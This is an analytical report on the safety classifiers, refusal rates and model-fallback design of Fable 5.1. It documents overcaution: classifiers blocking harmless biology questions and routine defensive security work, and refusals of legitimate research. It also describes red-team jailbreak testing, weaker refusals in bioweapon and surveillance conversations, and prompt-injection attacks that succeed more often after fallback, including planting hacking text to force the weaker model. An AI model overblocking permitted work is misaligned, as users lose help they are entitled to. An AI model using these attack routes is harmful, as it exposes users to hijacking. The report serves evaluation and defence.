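If only 15% of the biology fallbacks remain in the August version, then at least 85% of those at launch came from requests that Fable now answers, and the research requests that it still hands over made up at most 15%. This assumes that Anthropic tested both versions on a similar mix of requests, but the conclusion fits the complaints from June, which were mostly about simple questions.

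More people may have wanted help with research than asked Fable 5 for it, because professional biologists had little reason to keep using the model after the first few blocks. If Anthropic tested the update on requests from Fable 5's own users, the test would have included fewer research questions than biologists wanted to ask.

An 85% cut can still leave a noticeable problem when the starting rate is very high. In the June test with exam questions, the classifiers blocked 72% of the life sciences and chemistry questions. If the 85% cut applied to such questions, the classifiers would still block about 11% of them (0.72 × 0.15). A student who asks ten questions in an evening would go from about seven blocks to one, but would still be interrupted far more often than a classmate studying mathematics.

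### Anthropic's tests of the cybersecurity classifiers

The System Card gives better evidence about accuracy than the announcement because it reports separate tests for different kinds of cybersecurity work. The tests used real conversations and covered Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.

| Kind of work | Intended treatment on Fable 5.1 | How Fable 5.1 compared |
|---|---|---|
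| Searching source code for vulnerabilities | Allow | Fewer blocks than Fable 5; about level with Opus 5 |
| Searching binaries for vulnerabilities | Block | Better coverage than Sonnet 5, which missed some of these searches |
| Purely defensive work, such as patching | Allow | Far fewer blocks than Fable 5; more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 |

Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Opus 5 on the vulnerability searches, but Anthropic thinks the difference is probably noise.

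The result for source code mostly reflects the new rule, so it is weak evidence of better accuracy. The result for defensive work is stronger evidence, because blocking that work is a false positive under either policy. The 60% reduction therefore does not come entirely from reclassifying one activity as acceptable, though the new rule may have helped indirectly.

A low block rate alone does not show that a classifier is accurate. Sonnet 5 interrupted less defensive work than Fable 5.1, but it also let through some of the binary vulnerability searches that Anthropic wanted to stop. Opus 5 is a more useful comparison because it handled those searches about as well as Fable 5.1 and still blocked less defensive work. Fable 5.1's wider safety margin therefore seems to burden mainly people doing routine defence.

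A language model decided which sessions were purely defensive, and it will have made some mistakes. If 2 of every 100 sessions it labelled defensive were really attacks, a perfect classifier would block those two and appear to have a false-positive rate of 2%. These errors matter less for the ranking, as long as Anthropic gave every model the same sessions.

Anthropic took the defensive sample from conversations with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If it tested the classifiers on those models' replies, it may have underestimated how often Fable 5.1 gets interrupted. The classifiers check replies as well as requests, and Fable 5.1 is better than the older models at security work, so its replies to the same requests might contain more technical detail and set off the classifiers more often.

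These tests also can't confirm the 60% figure, even if every label was right, because Anthropic selected particular kinds of conversation for them. The 60% is an average over Claude Code sessions, most of which probably have little to do with security.

### Refusals by the model itself

The System Card also reports over-refusal rates, which measure refusals by the models themselves rather than blocks by the classifiers. Anthropic gave its models harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how often they declined.

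| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | Not offered there |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, so the over-refusal rate doesn't include requests that the classifiers would block. On the API, Fable 5 declined about one in 10,000 of these harmless requests, but its classifiers blocked every high-school biology question in the June exam test.

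Refusal rates are higher on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt (standing instructions that include advice on safety). The rate there fell from 0.59% to 0.34%, a drop larger than the margins of error, so Fable 5.1 is probably a little less prone to refuse. The difference is one harmless request in 400, and these were requests on sensitive subjects, which most people rarely make.

### How often does Fable 5.1 still intervene?

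The effect of a 60% reduction depends on how often a user was interrupted before. A developer who was interrupted in one session out of ten could now be interrupted in one out of 25, and may hardly notice the safeguards. Someone who was interrupted five times per session could still be interrupted twice, which would be a serious nuisance. At the June launch, Anthropic gave an overall rate of less than 5% of sessions. It did not update that figure with Fable 5.1, and it has not published separate rates for biologists, security professionals or ordinary programmers. It also has not published how much of the 60% comes from the new rule and how much from better accuracy.

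Several testers recorded how often Opus took over from Fable 5.1 during benchmarks, which gives some idea of the absolute rate. None of them ran the old and new safeguards side by side, so every comparison with Fable 5 is approximate.

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | About 20.9% of cases | 8.6% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks | About 4% of output tokens |
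| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs) | 100% of tasks | 72% of attempts, under 1% of turns |
| Toolathlon (office and online work) | No figure | 4.6% of trials |

The first row is the closest to an outside check. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals "remain frequent" on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, and that Opus helped with 23 of the 267 tasks (8.6%) on Terminal-Bench 2.1. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* gives a rate of 20.9% for Fable 5 on the same benchmark. The drop from 20.9% to 8.6% is a 59% reduction, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

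The match is encouraging, but some of it is probably luck. BestHub is a secondary source, and the two tests may have used different settings. The benchmark also mixes subjects, so some of the fall may come from the biology update. Anthropic's 60% refers to cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code sessions, not the share of benchmark tasks that needed Opus.

Vals AI also calculated Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with every task that Opus helped with counted as a failure. The score drops by 16 tasks, from 85.02% to 79.03%. This means that, with the fallback to Opus, Fable 5.1 still completed 16 of the 23 affected tasks, or about 70%, compared with 86% of the tasks it did alone. The rate may be lower because the affected tasks were harder.

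The two figures in the second row measure different things, so they aren't evidence that fallbacks halved. In June, Artificial Analysis counted the tasks in which a fallback occurred. In September, it measured the share of all output text that the fallback models wrote. Most of the June fallbacks were on science questions, which need much shorter answers than long programming tasks. If 8 tasks in 100 go to Opus and use 5,000 tokens each, while the other 92 use 20,000 each, Opus writes only about 2% of the text. A rate of 8% of tasks could therefore easily correspond to 4% of tokens or less, with no improvement. Artificial Analysis also seems to have changed the index over the summer, since Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June and 62 in September.

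On ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program with its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Searching a binary for vulnerabilities also involves working out what it does, which may be why the classifiers react so strongly to this benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, alone and in teams of agents, Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts, but it completed under 1% of all turns.

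Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupt most attempts at this work but very few turns, because the attempts are so long and every turn is another chance of a block. For a user with a fallback, the share of turns blocked is the better guide to how much of the work Fable did, but the share of attempts interrupted matters much more to a developer whose program stops at the first block.

Toolathlon's tasks are closer to what most customers do, covering office software, online shops, data analysis and web research. Anthropic ran 324 trials with Fable 5.1's classifiers on. Opus 4.8 completed some or all of the work in 11 trials, and the classifiers ended four others, which counted as failures. Most of these 15 interruptions (4.6% of trials) were probably false positives, since the tasks are ordinary business work. The rate seems high for a model whose safeguards Anthropic had just made more precise. It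 may still be an improvement on Fable 5, but Anthropic did not report the same test for that model with its classifiers on.

Biologists have less reason to expect a reduction. LatchBio, a company that develops tests of biological data analysis, found that Fable 5.1's safeguards still refused many biology requests, including benign ones. Outside LatchBio's biosecurity tasks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a format used for measurements of individual cells, so the data may have triggered some of the blocks. LatchBio's tasks resemble professional research, which Anthropic still intends to hand over to Opus, so the result doesn't contradict the 85% figure, but it does show that the figure means little for a working scientist.

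Another outside test, reported in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), can't show a reduction in policy blocks because Endor Labs had found none with Fable 5 on the same 200 security-related coding tasks. Fable 5.1 finished all 200 without a failed run. The share of Fable's fixes that passed the security tests rose from 19.6% to 37.4%, probably because of a better model and fewer timeouts.

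Fewer interventions also don't guarantee that users lose less performance to the safeguards. Mythos and Fable are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports scores of about 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5, a gap of three points. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 is five points. The scores have standard errors of about two points, so the gap may not have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank. One likely reason is that Opus 4.8 still takes over blocked cybersecurity tasks. Fable has improved since June and Opus 4.8 has not, so each remaining block now causes a larger drop in performance.

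## Does blocking fewer legitimate requests let more misuse through?

Blocking fewer legitimate requests can let more misuse through, but how much that matters depends on what gets through. As an invented example, suppose Fable receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A replacement classifier blocks only 0.4% of the harmless requests, or about 4,000. If it still blocks 99 harmful requests, about 6,000 more legitimate requests get an answer and no more harmful ones do. If it blocks only 95, four more harmful requests get an answer as well.

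### The cost of a miss

With the lower recall, the new classifier avoids 6,000 mistaken blocks but misses four more cases of misuse, so it is worse than the old one if a miss does more than 1,500 times as much harm as a mistaken block. Suppose a mistaken block does $5 of harm by wasting a few minutes of the user's time or leading to a slightly worse answer. The old classifier would then be better only if a miss did more than $7,500 of harm.

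Plenty of misuse does less damage than that. If someone gets help defacing a local club's website, the club may lose an afternoon restoring it, which hardly justifies interrupting 1,500 people. Preventing help with a biological weapon does justify it, even though a single reply is very unlikely to lead to an attack. If an attack would do $1 billion of damage, a miss passes the break-even point once it raises the chance of an attack by about 1 in 130,000. A serious epidemic would cost far more than $1 billion, so an even smaller increase would be enough.

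When a safeguard misses misuse, the damage is only what the reply adds to what the person could do anyway, so a reply that repeats a textbook does almost no damage. A mistaken block can also cost much more than $5, for example if it delays the repair of a flaw in a hospital's software. Both points favour looser safeguards in cybersecurity, where attackers have many other tools and defenders need much the same help as attackers do.

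Recall per request can also make a classifier look safer than it is, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. With a 5% chance per attempt, that rises to over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises one version of a request will often recognise the next. A long run of blocks may also draw attention to the account, and Anthropic uses access controls and later monitoring as further defences. Still, testing a classifier against a persistent attacker is more informative than testing it on a fixed list of requests.

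### Tests of the cybersecurity safeguards

Anthropic published both kinds of test for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. According to the System Card, the classifiers flagged every example in Anthropic's internal set of harmful requests, which covers prohibited uses and high-risk dual use.

A test is saturated when good systems all get full marks on it, so it can no longer show which is better. It can still rule out a large loss of protection. If the classifiers missed 5% of requests like these, their chance of a perfect score on 100 examples would be only about 0.6%. If they missed 1%, the chance would be about 37%, so a test of that size couldn't distinguish 99% recall from 100%. More examples would narrow the range, but even a very large set can't show how the classifiers would do against attacks unlike any in it, which are the kind serious attackers look for.

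The score also depends on what Anthropic counts as harmful. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for any vulnerability, so the test presumably leaves out such searches, including the hardest ones, which Anthropic classed as high-risk in July. Otherwise the classifiers could hardly have scored 100%.

To simulate a persistent attacker, Anthropic used a language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This model could call Fable up to 400 times per attempt, and an automated test checked whether it had reached its goal in a closed environment. The attacker's success rate was 4.5% against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, a difference too small to be meaningful.

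This is the best evidence that Anthropic reduced false positives without weakening protection. Fable 5.1's classifiers interrupt far less defensive work than Fable 5's, yet the attacker did no better. A 4.5% success rate is still about one in 22, and because Fable 5.1 writes better exploits than Fable 5, each success could be more useful to an attacker. However, some of the tasks involve old flaws such as Log4Shell, for which attackers can find working code elsewhere.

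Anthropic also hired two companies, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, to try to get past the safeguards. A third, Gray Swan, ran its own automated attacker.

| Tester | Amount of testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
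| Gray Swan | 24 files of code, each with a known vulnerability | No working exploits |
| Gray Swan | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one contained only work its policy permits. Six of the other ten produced no exploit. In the remaining four, the testers obtained a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw, but a less capable model had supplied the crucial steps.

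Real attackers can also use several models, so it is only partly reassuring that Fable 5.1 produced no exploit alone. The risk depends on whether its contribution made the exploit easier to get. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added nothing. That is plausible for documented flaws, but it is a prediction, whereas after Amazon's report in June, Anthropic tested weaker models on the same tasks and published the results.

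The outside testing was also fairly brief, at 74 hours, or about two working weeks for one person. Anthropic says that before Fable 5's launch, its own teams, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking that model's safeguards, and they found no universal jailbreak either. Fable 5.1's safeguards follow the same design and did not need testing from scratch, but retraining a classifier can open gaps that the earlier testers could not have found.

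Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities in the code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic doesn't count this as a failure because it now allows both. The tests measure how well the safeguards enforce Anthropic's current rules, so they can't show whether attackers benefit from what those rules now allow.

### The model itself refuses less reliably

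Anthropic also tested how the model handles harmful requests when the production safeguards aren't applied. One test used single harmful requests in the same policy areas and languages as the over-refusal test. In others, another Claude model played a user with a harmful goal over a longer conversation, and Anthropic counted how often the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

| Share of safe responses, without production safeguards | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
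|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, API | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| Single harmful requests, Claude.ai | 99.54% | 99.53% |
| Conversations about biological weapons, API | 94% | 73% |
| Conversations about biological weapons, Claude.ai | 92% | 89% |

For single requests on the API, the share of harmful replies rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%, though this is probably less serious than it looks. Opus 5 also did better than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such replies strictly, although many of them discouraged drug use. The result is weak evidence about misuse involving weapons or hacking.

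The biological weapons result is more worrying, because the share of conversations with an inappropriate reply rose from 6% to 27%. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, since a similar test about self-harm had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. An inappropriate reply also doesn't necessarily contain usable instructions. Anthropic's experts found in several policy areas that the model still declined to give the most dangerous steps even when it engaged more than it should have. They also found that it sometimes became more permissive later in a conversation.

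On Claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt prevented most of the decline. This helps less on the API, where developers write their own instructions and someone planning to misuse the model has no reason to include safety advice.

A harmful request has to get past both the model and the classifier, so when the model refuses less often, the classifier has to catch more. If the classifier misses 1% of harmful conversations and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then 6 in 10,000 harmful conversations get past both when the model fails in 6% of them, and 27 in 10,000 do when it fails in 27%. To bring that back down to 6, the classifier could miss only about 0.2% of harmful conversations.

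In practice, the model's and the classifier's mistakes are probably related, since a well-disguised request may get past both. More misuse would then get through than calculated here. However, a harmful reply gives the classifier more to detect.

Safeguards matter a lot in biology because Anthropic believes that without them, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and Mythos 5.1 is more capable. But there is much less public evidence about the biology classifier than about the cybersecurity ones, because the automated attacker and the three companies all tested cybersecurity. For biology, outsiders have little more than Anthropic's assurance in August that the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research.

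In June, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, so it rarely mattered if the model was too willing to help. Since August it has let many more through, and in September Anthropic put it on a model that refuses less reliably, which adds to the concern. Anthropic says the production safeguards helped offset the weaker results in its tests, but gives no figure.

The model itself does not seem to have become much less reliable at refusing cybersecurity misuse. Anthropic reports that it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did.

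Classifiers also can't make up for weaker refusals in subjects they don't cover. In conversations about tracking and surveillance, the rate of appropriate behaviour on the API fell from 96% to 73%. The biology and cybersecurity classifiers aren't designed to detect someone compiling a file on an activist.

### A wider margin with fewer false positives

In the System Card, Anthropic says that it chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and that they produce fewer false positives. Normally, a wider margin means more false positives. Anthropic probably means that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 and a wider margin than Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often.

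Both statements could be true even if the margin were also wider than Fable 5's, because the margin is measured from the point where the requests Anthropic wants to guard begin, and the rule on source code moved that point. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look. If Anthropic guarded everything from 50 upwards on Fable 5 and blocked from 30, the margin would be 20 points. If it guarded from 70 and blocked from 45 on Fable 5.1, the margin would be 25 points, but requests scoring between 30 and 45 would now get through.

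Better accuracy would reduce false positives further. The number of people a margin affects depends on how many harmless requests fall inside it, not just on its width.

### Refinement or loosening?

Anthropic says its safeguards have become more precise, which makes its models more useful "without compromising on safety".

In *Anthropic’s safety story is getting harder to trust*, the pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026) accepts that fewer interventions can be real progress, but warns that they can also be "a quiet loosening of guardrails dressed up as refinement", because a filter that intervenes less often isn't necessarily better at catching misuse. The question is fair, but the post gives no example of an attack that the new safeguards missed.

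Anthropic had a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards, since the interruptions were driving some customers to other models. But it had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards over time, so it had planned some relaxation from the start.

Anthropic was also fairly open about the loosening, announcing both the new permission to look for vulnerabilities and the more lenient boundary in biology. The August biology update can be both a loosening, as Constantin's headline describes it, and an improvement, as Anthropic's does.

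People still disagree about whether protection suffered. The tests are fairly good evidence that it did not suffer for the cyberattacks Anthropic still wants to block. Anthropic's claim about biology may well be true, but there are no comparable public tests to support it.

A small loss would matter more in biology, too. In the invented example, suppose recall had fallen only from 99% to 98%. One more harmful request would get through, and there would be 6,000 fewer mistaken blocks, worth $30,000 at $5 each. The trade would be bad if that request added more than about a 1 in 33,000 chance of a $1 billion attack. Testers would need hundreds of harmful examples, and probably thousands, to detect such a small change in recall. Anthropic could publish the result without revealing any of the questions.

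### The risk tier and the word "critical"

The harm from misuse that gets past the safeguards depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.1's hacking ability is debatable. Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for this ability. A Tier 1 model can help with known methods of attack but still needs people to carry out a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run an operation entirely on its own and develop new ways to attack. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, partly because it has yet to see novel offensive capability, but acknowledges that the model is getting closer to Tier 2.

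That is a weak reason, because most of the exploit tests in the System Card start from known flaws. In one, the model had to exploit such flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with several of the usual defences switched on. It gained full control in 222 of 410 runs. Such a result can show great skill, but it is little evidence of whether the model would invent something new. The test on open-source programs did require the model to find its own way into fully patched software, and the 17 successful takeovers seem close to the ability Anthropic says it has not seen.

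The choice of tier has little effect on the current safeguards, since Anthropic added extra blocks anyway. It matters more when Anthropic decides how far to relax them. If the model is already in Tier 2, a missed case of misuse is more harmful than Anthropic assumes, so reducing false positives justifies less loss of recall than it would in a lower tier.

Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 also leaves room for jailbreaks one level below critical, which could still be serious. Critical is the highest of five levels on the scale that Anthropic drafted in July, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. The System Card's example of a critical jailbreak rates high on all four of the scale's criteria. In June, Anthropic said it expected people to find some narrow jailbreaks that unblock specific harmful behaviour.

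The scale also gives a lower rating to jailbreaks that are hard to find. One that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability. This makes sense for deciding how urgently Anthropic should respond, because a secret jailbreak spreads more slowly than one posted on a forum. But a foreign intelligence service could do the months of work, tell nobody, and use the jailbreak against important targets. Reviewers can raise a rating if they think the formula understates the danger, but only for jailbreaks they know about.

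None of the published tests suggests that such a jailbreak exists for Fable 5.1. The individual results are better evidence of its robustness than the absence of a critical rating, because fairly poor safeguards could also avoid that rating.

### Reported misuse

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no publicly known cases of attackers misusing Fable 5.1. This is only mildly encouraging, because successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet and victims may never learn which model the attackers used.

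Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed public account of misuse of Claude. It came out in September but covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, before Fable 5.1 existed. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was distillation, which means using a model's output to copy its abilities.

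Fable 5's safeguards may have kept attackers away. Other possible explanations are that the model was on sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months, and that attackers found the weaker models good enough. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, describes a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. In another case, an intruder used one stolen developer token to gain full administrative access to a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

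One case is directly relevant to the decision to allow vulnerability discovery. A Chinese-speaking group that used Claude ran a research program against a major security product and found several zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. So attackers do want help finding flaws, and Anthropic can't assume that mainly defenders will use such help. But the group found these flaws without Fable, so a block on Fable alone would not have stopped it.

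As Martin notes, Anthropic did not say how much misuse it detects overall. Without a count for each model and month, outsiders can't tell whether misuse rose after the safeguards changed. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, points out that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them, and warns that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone encourages or requires it. Anthropic's previous report of this kind came out ten months earlier, in November 2025. If it keeps to that pace, any misuse of Fable 5.1 it detected in the autumn may not become public until mid-2027.

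## What is still blocked, and what happens to a blocked request?

Fable 5.1 still switches to Opus for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning binaries for vulnerabilities, according to The Rundown's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. In biology, Anthropic lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as affected areas, and advises against using Fable for professional research or drug development. Two smaller categories concern AI itself.

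| Field | Examples of blocked requests | Which model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Penetration testing, writing exploits, searching binaries for flaws | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | Systems for training a model across many machines, AI chip design | Opus 5 |
| Extracting Fable's reasoning | Asking for its private working word for word | None |

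Suppose a bank hires a consultant to attack its network before criminals do. The consultant finds an outdated server and asks Fable for code that exploits a known flaw to get in. The bank has agreed to this in writing, but the classifier cannot check the contract, so the request goes to Opus 4.8. A chemist looking for a flu drug might ask for a molecule that inhibits one of the virus's enzymes. This request involves both virology and molecular design, so it should go to Opus 5.

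People who do more routine security work should also expect interruptions. Anthropic's help page says Fable can assist with such tasks but warns of "high fallback rates". Amazon, which offers the model through its cloud service, tells developers that Fable 5.1 refuses at "materially higher" rates than previous Claude models and advises them to plan for refusals as a normal outcome. Amazon is probably comparing it with the Opus and Sonnet models, since Anthropic's tests show fewer blocks on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

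Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Fable's reasoning to stop competitors from training their own models on it. This can also block requests from ordinary developers, because a common way to get better answers is to have a model fill in a "reasoning" field before it replies. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead.

A user can set off a block without typing anything suspicious. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder could lose access to Fable because one document in it describes malware.

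### In the apps and in Claude Code

After a fallback in one of Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. Someone who overlooks the notice and the label on each reply could work for hours with the weaker model.

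Opus has safeguards too and may also block the request. The user can then reword it or, for defensive security work, apply for looser safeguards on Opus.

Claude Code now switches models in the same way. Users can turn switching off in the settings of both the apps and Claude Code. If they do, a block pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message and try Fable again or manually send it to a weaker model.

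### On the API

Developers who use the API have more control but must set up the fallback themselves. Without a fallback, they receive a refusal that names the category, such as cybersecurity or biology. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that only checks for errors will miss it.

With the simplest option, which is still in beta, the API retries a blocked request on the model Anthropic recommends for the request's category. Developers can instead name up to three models for the API to try in order. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted choices for Fable 5.1, so a developer can send blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.

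That makes the choice of Opus 4.8 in the apps look odd, since anyone can select Opus 5 there before asking. A likely reason is that Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Going straight to the older model avoids a second block but gives some users a weaker answer than Opus 5 would have.

After a fallback, the API records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in that conversation directly to that model. This avoids paying for a block on every turn, but one mistaken block can keep Fable out of the rest of the conversation, much as in the apps.

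Anthropic charges for blocks in biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction even when Fable writes nothing, but it doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. tbreak reports that Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens. A toxicologist who submits 200,000 tokens of research papers could pay $2 for a refusal, and then about $1 more for Opus 5 to read the same papers at half the price. Anthropic gives a credit for some of the cost of moving stored text to the new model, but the toxicologist would still have saved money by choosing Opus 5 at the start.

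Anthropic charges for these blocks to discourage people from testing the safeguards at scale. It charges only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, which implies that mistaken blocks were still more common in cybersecurity in September. The toxicologist pays even when the blocked work is legitimate, because Anthropic meant to block it and doesn't count it as a false positive.

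### How much worse is the answer?

In biology, the answer may not be much worse. Anthropic's System Card compares Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, with Opus 5 on several kinds of laboratory and data work:

| Task | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing gene activity across a slice of tissue | 77.6% | 72.5% |
| Designing new proteins | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% |
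| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| Data problems that human experts did not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% |

Opus 5 is a few points behind on most of these tasks and ahead on two, so a biologist who gets Opus 5 loses less than the complaints about Fable might suggest, provided Opus 5's own safeguards allow the work. But these results also weaken the case for the block, because if Opus 5 is almost as useful for research, it may be almost as useful for misuse. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable's level of biological capability and can't help a malicious user as much. That could still be true, since these benchmarks test beneficial work and may leave out the skills that matter most for weapons.

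The loss is larger in cybersecurity, where the fallback is Opus 4.8, an older and much weaker model. The fallback model can't read Fable 5.1's private reasoning, so the API drops it. If a block interrupts a streamed reply, Opus continues from the text already written, but if the developer asked for the whole reply at once, Opus starts again without that text.

Sometimes no model finishes a blocked task. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, which Anthropic says probably lowered its overall result. It still completed 41.7% of the tasks in full, compared with 39.6% for Opus 5.

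On Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, below the 79.9% that Opus 4.8 scored with its classifiers off. If Fable had succeeded in the four trials that its classifiers ended, it would have scored 79.0%. The classifiers may therefore explain about half of the gap, but the gap is small enough that chance may explain part of it.

When a main agent starts helpers by calling the model from inside one of its tools, the helpers do not inherit its fallback setting. Suppose the main agent gives each of ten helpers part of a program to check, and a classifier blocks one of them. Without its own fallback, that helper returns an empty reply marked as a refusal. The main agent may wait for a result that never comes. Worse, it may take the empty reply to mean that the helper found no problems, and the developer may not discover that part of the program went unchecked.

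A working fallback prevents most of this. In Anthropic's ProgramBench tests, teams of agents carried on after Opus 5 had stepped in.

### Fallback models are easier to hijack

Falling back can also make a user less secure, because the task goes to an older model, and older models are usually worse at resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's private messages. If the agent obeys, the attacker doesn't need access to the user's account.

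Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browsing agent in 110 simulated environments with ten attacks in each. With the extra protections against prompt injection turned off, 29 of the 1,100 attacks succeeded. Of those, 21 succeeded after a fallback, 20 against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5.

Fallbacks happened in about 16% of attempts but accounted for a much larger share of the attacker's successes. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, or about 121, and the attacker succeeded in roughly 17% of those. When Fable 5.1 handled the task alone, the attacker succeeded in about 0.9% of attempts.

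Other tests give very different pictures of the gap:

| Test | Success after a fallback | Success against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 21 of about 176 (12%) | 8 of about 924 (0.9%) |
| Coding, original automated attacker | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | Roughly 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Fixed set of attacks from public contests | 1 of 1,653 (0.06%) | 4 of 5,471 (0.07%) |

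The security company Gray Swan built the two automated attackers and ran the test that used attacks from its contests. Falling back made no measurable difference in that test.

The way each test produced its attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Gray Swan trained its original coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8. Both sets of attacks should therefore work better on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.1. The contest attacks had worked on many different models, so they didn't put Opus 4.8 at a particular disadvantage. The requests that set off a classifier may also have contained more effective attacks to begin with.

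The gap can still cause harm, since real attackers can also practise on older models. An attacker might even add text about hacking to a web page to set off the cybersecurity classifier and get the weaker model.

Anthropic's other defences reduce the danger. Its products scan incoming material for hidden instructions, and a feature called auto mode checks actions before the agent takes them. With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 browser attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, and Anthropic judged all the attacks that succeeded without it to be of low severity. Developers who build their own agents on the API face more risk because they may not have these protections. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, 12.8% of attacks succeeded even with Anthropic's scanning.

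Fallbacks have a smaller effect on how Claude behaves towards users who want to do harm. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations on each of several configurations and found that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 without them. The weaker fallback models sometimes answer harmful requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A block therefore doesn't always lead to a safer reply, but the drawback is minor because the weaker models' answers are also less useful to an attacker.

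### Should a blocked task fail instead?

One proposed remedy is to let users choose to have a blocked task fail, or at least go to Opus 5. In the apps and Claude Code, users can already make a blocked task fail by using the setting that pauses a conversation after a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* shows that this setting existed before Fable 5.2. On the API, a blocked task fails unless the developer has set up a fallback.

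Pausing is a good choice for an agent that can read private email or spend money, because a delay does less damage than a hijacking. It doesn't suit someone asking a quick question, or an overnight job that nobody is there to restart. Switching is on by default, so people who have never heard of prompt injection get the riskier option. Anthropic could reduce that risk by pausing instead of switching when an agent has access to sensitive accounts.

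Sending blocked requests to Opus 5 would probably help too, but less than the browser test suggests. Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker also succeeded against Opus 5, and Opus 5 passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

### Who can get looser safeguards?

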